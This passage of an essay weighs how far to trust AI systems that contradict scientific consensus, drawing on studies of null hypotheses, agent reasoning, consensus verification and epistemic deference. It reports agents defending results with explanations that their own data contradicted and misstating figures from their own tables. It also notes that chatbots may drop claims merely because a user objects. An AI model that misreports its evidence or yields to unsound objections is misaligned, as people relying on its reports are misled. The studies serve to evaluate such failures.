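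Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who investigates faulty research, told the news agency AFP that the paper came with data but no prompts, so nobody could tell what its authors had asked Grok to do. That omission is more damaging here than in the unit distance case, where readers could check the proof itself. A chatbot told to argue against human-caused warming can produce such a paper whether or not the claim is true. If Grok was given that instruction, the paper's existence has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and adds no evidence to what its human authors had already said. Grok's name at the top may still make an old argument look new, or the human authors look neutral.

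### How often models propose that there is no effect

These two cases show that AI systems can produce good and bad contrarian claims, but not how often they produce either. A related study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), extracted the puzzle addressed by each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The researchers gave the puzzles to 26 AI models, without the preprints' own hypotheses, and asked for new ones. They then asked the preprints' authors to rate the models' hypotheses, and 6,749 replied.

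A separate program searched the hypotheses for null ones, which state that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Human authors seldom proposed these, and every model proposed them even less often. In the abstract, Bao and colleagues make the stronger claim that no model proposes them spontaneously. They think the models learned this tendency from the scientific literature, since researchers rarely publish results that show no effect.

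A null hypothesis is dissent only if specialists believe the effect exists. When they do, denying the effect is more likely to be right than proposing a rival theory, so models that seldom suggest that something has no effect are poor at an especially promising kind of dissent. The study tested how models respond to general requests for ideas, and they might well propose many null hypotheses if asked for them directly.

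Bao and colleagues also examined almost 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025. In medicine and social science, the share of abstracts without any null claim had been falling, then rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The timing fits their theory that AI discourages null claims, but many other things changed in those years.

### Agents that misread their own evidence

A dissenter needs to notice when evidence contradicts a belief. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) tested how well AI agents do this in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as running a molecular simulation, mainly required following a procedure. Others, such as identifying the chemicals in a solution, required agents to form a hypothesis and test it.

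In 68% of the records analysed, an AI agent gathered evidence but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised its view because of contrary evidence in only 26%, and used several independent tests to assess one hypothesis in only 7%. Changing the software that managed the agents had little effect. On the hardest tasks, examples of successful work helped only when the examples were nearly complete.

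Some of these figures probably sound worse than they are. Agents ignored evidence most often in procedural tasks (82%), where an unused result may do no harm, and less often when they had to test hypotheses (60%). Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, also labelled the steps in the records. The other two were GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, and stronger models than all three have appeared since. The percentages would also be easier to interpret alongside the same count for human scientists, who ignore evidence too. Even so, an agent that rarely responds to contrary evidence is poorly suited to judging whether a whole field has overlooked evidence.

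In a smaller experiment, Eulig (2026, *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*) gave agents a simulated light detector buried in ice and asked whether the arrival times of light could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, and 3 of 8 with two other models, the agent reached a result that looked right but defended it with an explanation that its own data contradicted or did not support.

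Three of these runs went wrong in the same way. The agents measured the fraction of light that arrived in the early part of each event, which they defined relative to the event's total duration. At 10 metres from the detector, this fraction was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons in their data, so the method seemed to work. The agents attributed the difference to a sharper initial burst from electrons. But muon events had a larger fraction of their light in the first nanosecond, 0.37 compared with 0.17 for electron events. The electron events had a higher early fraction because they lasted longer, which made their early part longer too. At 25 metres both fractions were 0.51, so the method could not distinguish the two particles.

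Eulig also ran something close to a test of dissent, giving five agents background information that was partly false. All five rejected the false part after looking at the data. But one defended its choice of measurement by citing a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, when its own table showed less than 7. The agents were not always as strict with their own ideas as with what they had been told. Five runs are very few, and a false sentence in a prompt is much easier to reject than the shared opinion of a scientific field.

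### Contradicting experts for lack of evidence

An AI system can also contradict specialists because it hasn't found what they know. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 718 claims whose status experts had recorded in databases, such as that one protein activates another or that a reported planet exists. The models had to decide whether the consensus supported or refuted each claim.

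On 406 of the claims, all from molecular biology, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the experts 60% of the time when it had one relevant abstract chosen by experts, but only 52% of the time when it had five abstracts found by a search engine. Both times it answered "refute" too often, because it treated a lack of support as evidence against the claim. Systems that kept searching and recorded what they found did considerably better, and the best agreed with the experts on 86% of the claims from one of the databases.

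When a chatbot disagrees with experts, it helps to check which sources it used. If the disagreement disappears after a better search, it was not dissent, because the system lacked the evidence for the consensus.

None of these studies tested whether models can recognize a correct dissenter before the field does. Researchers could test this by training a model only on texts from before a dispute was settled. For example, a model trained on nothing later than 1925 could rate Wegener's theory alongside other unpopular theories of the time. The test would have to include theories that turned out to be wrong, because a model that rated every dissenter highly would also rate Wegener highly. Researchers would also need to screen the training texts carefully, since a modern preface to an old book could reveal which theories were right. And there is far less text from before 1925 than from the internet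 age, so a poor result might show only that the model was weak.

### Which markers carry over to AI

The markers that helped distinguish vindicated dissenters from failed ones came from human disputes. Those that depend on the evidence mostly apply to AI systems too, but those that depend on the dissenter mostly don't.

A proof that others can check is the best support for an AI system's claim against expert opinion, because the proof's value doesn't depend on its source. The same is true of a confirmed risky prediction, provided that it was recorded before anyone knew the result and that the result wasn't in the system's training data.

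Replication also carries over, provided that other people do it with their own equipment or methods. Running the same model again is closer to asking the same person twice. This is also why agreement among copies of a model counts for little: they share the same biases, which averaging their answers doesn't remove. Even without a shared bias, errors that tend to go together limit what more copies can add. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *r*, then *k* copies are worth only this many independent ones:

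*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

One hundred copies of a model with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 2 independent opinions. Asking a rival company's model may help less than one would hope, because Bao and colleagues found no sign that models from the same company produced more similar ideas than models from different companies. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did produce more varied ideas than ordinary chatbots, but varied ideas can still rest on the same mistaken facts.

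A real effect should still grow clearer as methods improve, and something similar happened to the unit distance proof. People shortened it and made its result much stronger. Support from unconnected specialists is also still useful. OpenAI chose the first outside mathematicians who checked the proof, which would be a serious weakness if readers had to take those mathematicians' word for it. But the Lean translations and later uses of the method support the proof regardless of whom OpenAI chose.

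It is still a good sign when an AI's claim conflicts with only one field. The counterexample contradicted an opinion about one problem but no proven theorem. Revision after a failed test is the weakest of the six markers for people, and it is weaker still for AI. A person usually loses some pride or reputation by giving up a public claim, while a chatbot may drop a claim because a user objected, whether or not the objection was sound.

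Credentials are hard to interpret even for human dissenters, and they are less informative for AI systems. A model's success on hard mathematics problems is not evidence of good judgement about climate, where nobody can check answers as quickly. The useful credential would be a record of all the model's past claims against the consensus in the same field, including those that turned out to be wrong.

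Persistence was already a poor guide to who was right, and for AI it is often just a setting, as the instruction to work for at least eight hours shows. Persistence did help the model find the unit distance proof by making its search more thorough, but it is no reason to believe a claim that nobody has checked.

Willingness to risk a career can't help us judge an AI system's claims, because the system has no career to lose. Scientists who stake their reputations on an unpopular claim probably believe it, although Fleischmann and Pons did so and were wrong. The people who publish an AI system's claims may have careers at risk, and a false proof would have embarrassed OpenAI. But OpenAI also stood to gain from a true one, so its confidence is not impartial evidence.

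### A thousand machine-made claims

AI systems can produce contrarian claims much faster than people can examine them. The first row of the table repeats the earlier example, in which 1% of 1,000 claims are true and a check passes 90% of the true ones. The other rows change only the share of false claims that pass the check. All the error rates are invented.

| False claims that pass the check | True claims passed | False claims passed | Chance that a passed claim is true |
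|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 20% | 9 | 198 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 0.1 | 99% |

The second row could describe a field where AI systems write convincing arguments. Wood warns in the *Remarks* that an AI will often persuade people that it has a proof more easily than it can find a correct one, and she thinks mathematicians are not ready for this. The last row is closer to a proof in Lean, where a false argument almost never passes. Contrarian claims from AI are therefore much easier to use in mathematics than in medicine or climate science, even if the same share of them is true.

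Volume makes the remaining errors more expensive. If the system makes 100,000 claims, the 5% check passes 900 true ones and about 4,950 false ones. Testing each of these properly for a week would take one specialist more than a century. Repeated attempts cause trouble too. If a system can submit 20 versions of the same false claim, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is:

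1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Bao and colleagues found that AI does this checking badly so far. None of the three AI judges they first tested had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. They then trained a model on those ratings. When it compared two hypotheses for the same paper, it agreed with the scientist about which was more probable roughly two-thirds of the time. That may be useful for routine ideas. But the scientists also rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more probable, so a filter trained to agree with them would tend to reject correct contrarian claims along with the wrong ones.

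Readers also need to know how many claims failed. The *Remarks* cover one success, which, as Wood points out, doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many Erdős problems it had tried or how many false proofs the model had produced. Even a complete count of solved problems would overstate successful dissent, because many solutions confirm what specialists expected.

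### Whether to defer to a more accurate source

Suppose an AI system eventually has a better record than the specialists. Some philosophers think that a person who recognizes an authority as more reliable should adopt its view and set their own reasons aside. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this idea to AI systems and then rejects it. The argument for the idea, as Lange presents it, is that if a source is right more often than you are, mixing your own opinion with its answer will only make you wrong more often.

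Lange proposes instead that an AI's answer should count as one reason among others, though often a strong one. People should normally defer to a system with a proven advantage, but should hold back or reconsider in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
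- The user has evidence that the system has probably not considered.

An AI system that contradicts a strong scientific consensus will usually meet the third condition. Simple arithmetic suggests that Lange is right to make an exception for it. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions of some kind the specialists are right 98% of the time and the AI 95%, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the chance that it is the AI is:

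(0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 28%

A system that is right 95% of the time overall is therefore probably wrong when it contradicts these specialists. If its overall accuracy rises to 99%, it has about a 67% chance of being right when they disagree. The more accurate source is then more likely to be right, as the track-record argument implies, but 99% confidence in its answer would be far too high.

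The same calculation is a reason not to always trust the specialists. Once the AI has the better record on the kind of question in dispute, ignoring it would mean choosing the less likely answer. That record is hard to establish because nobody yet knows the answers to the questions on which the AI and the experts disagree. A system can be right about thousands of questions on which everyone agrees and still be unreliable on those few.

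Lange also worries that AI systems often give no reasons that people can examine, so someone who defers to them loses their own grounds for belief and gets nothing in return. That would be a serious problem with an unexplained medical diagnosis, but it was not one with the unit distance proof, because the mathematicians could examine the reasoning themselves and did not have to defer.

He also worries that experts who defer to the AI will lose their skills. This would also make them a weaker check on it. The calculation above assumes that the specialists and the AI make mistakes independently. If specialists start taking their answers from the AI, they will share its mistakes, and their agreement with it will no longer be evidence that it is right.
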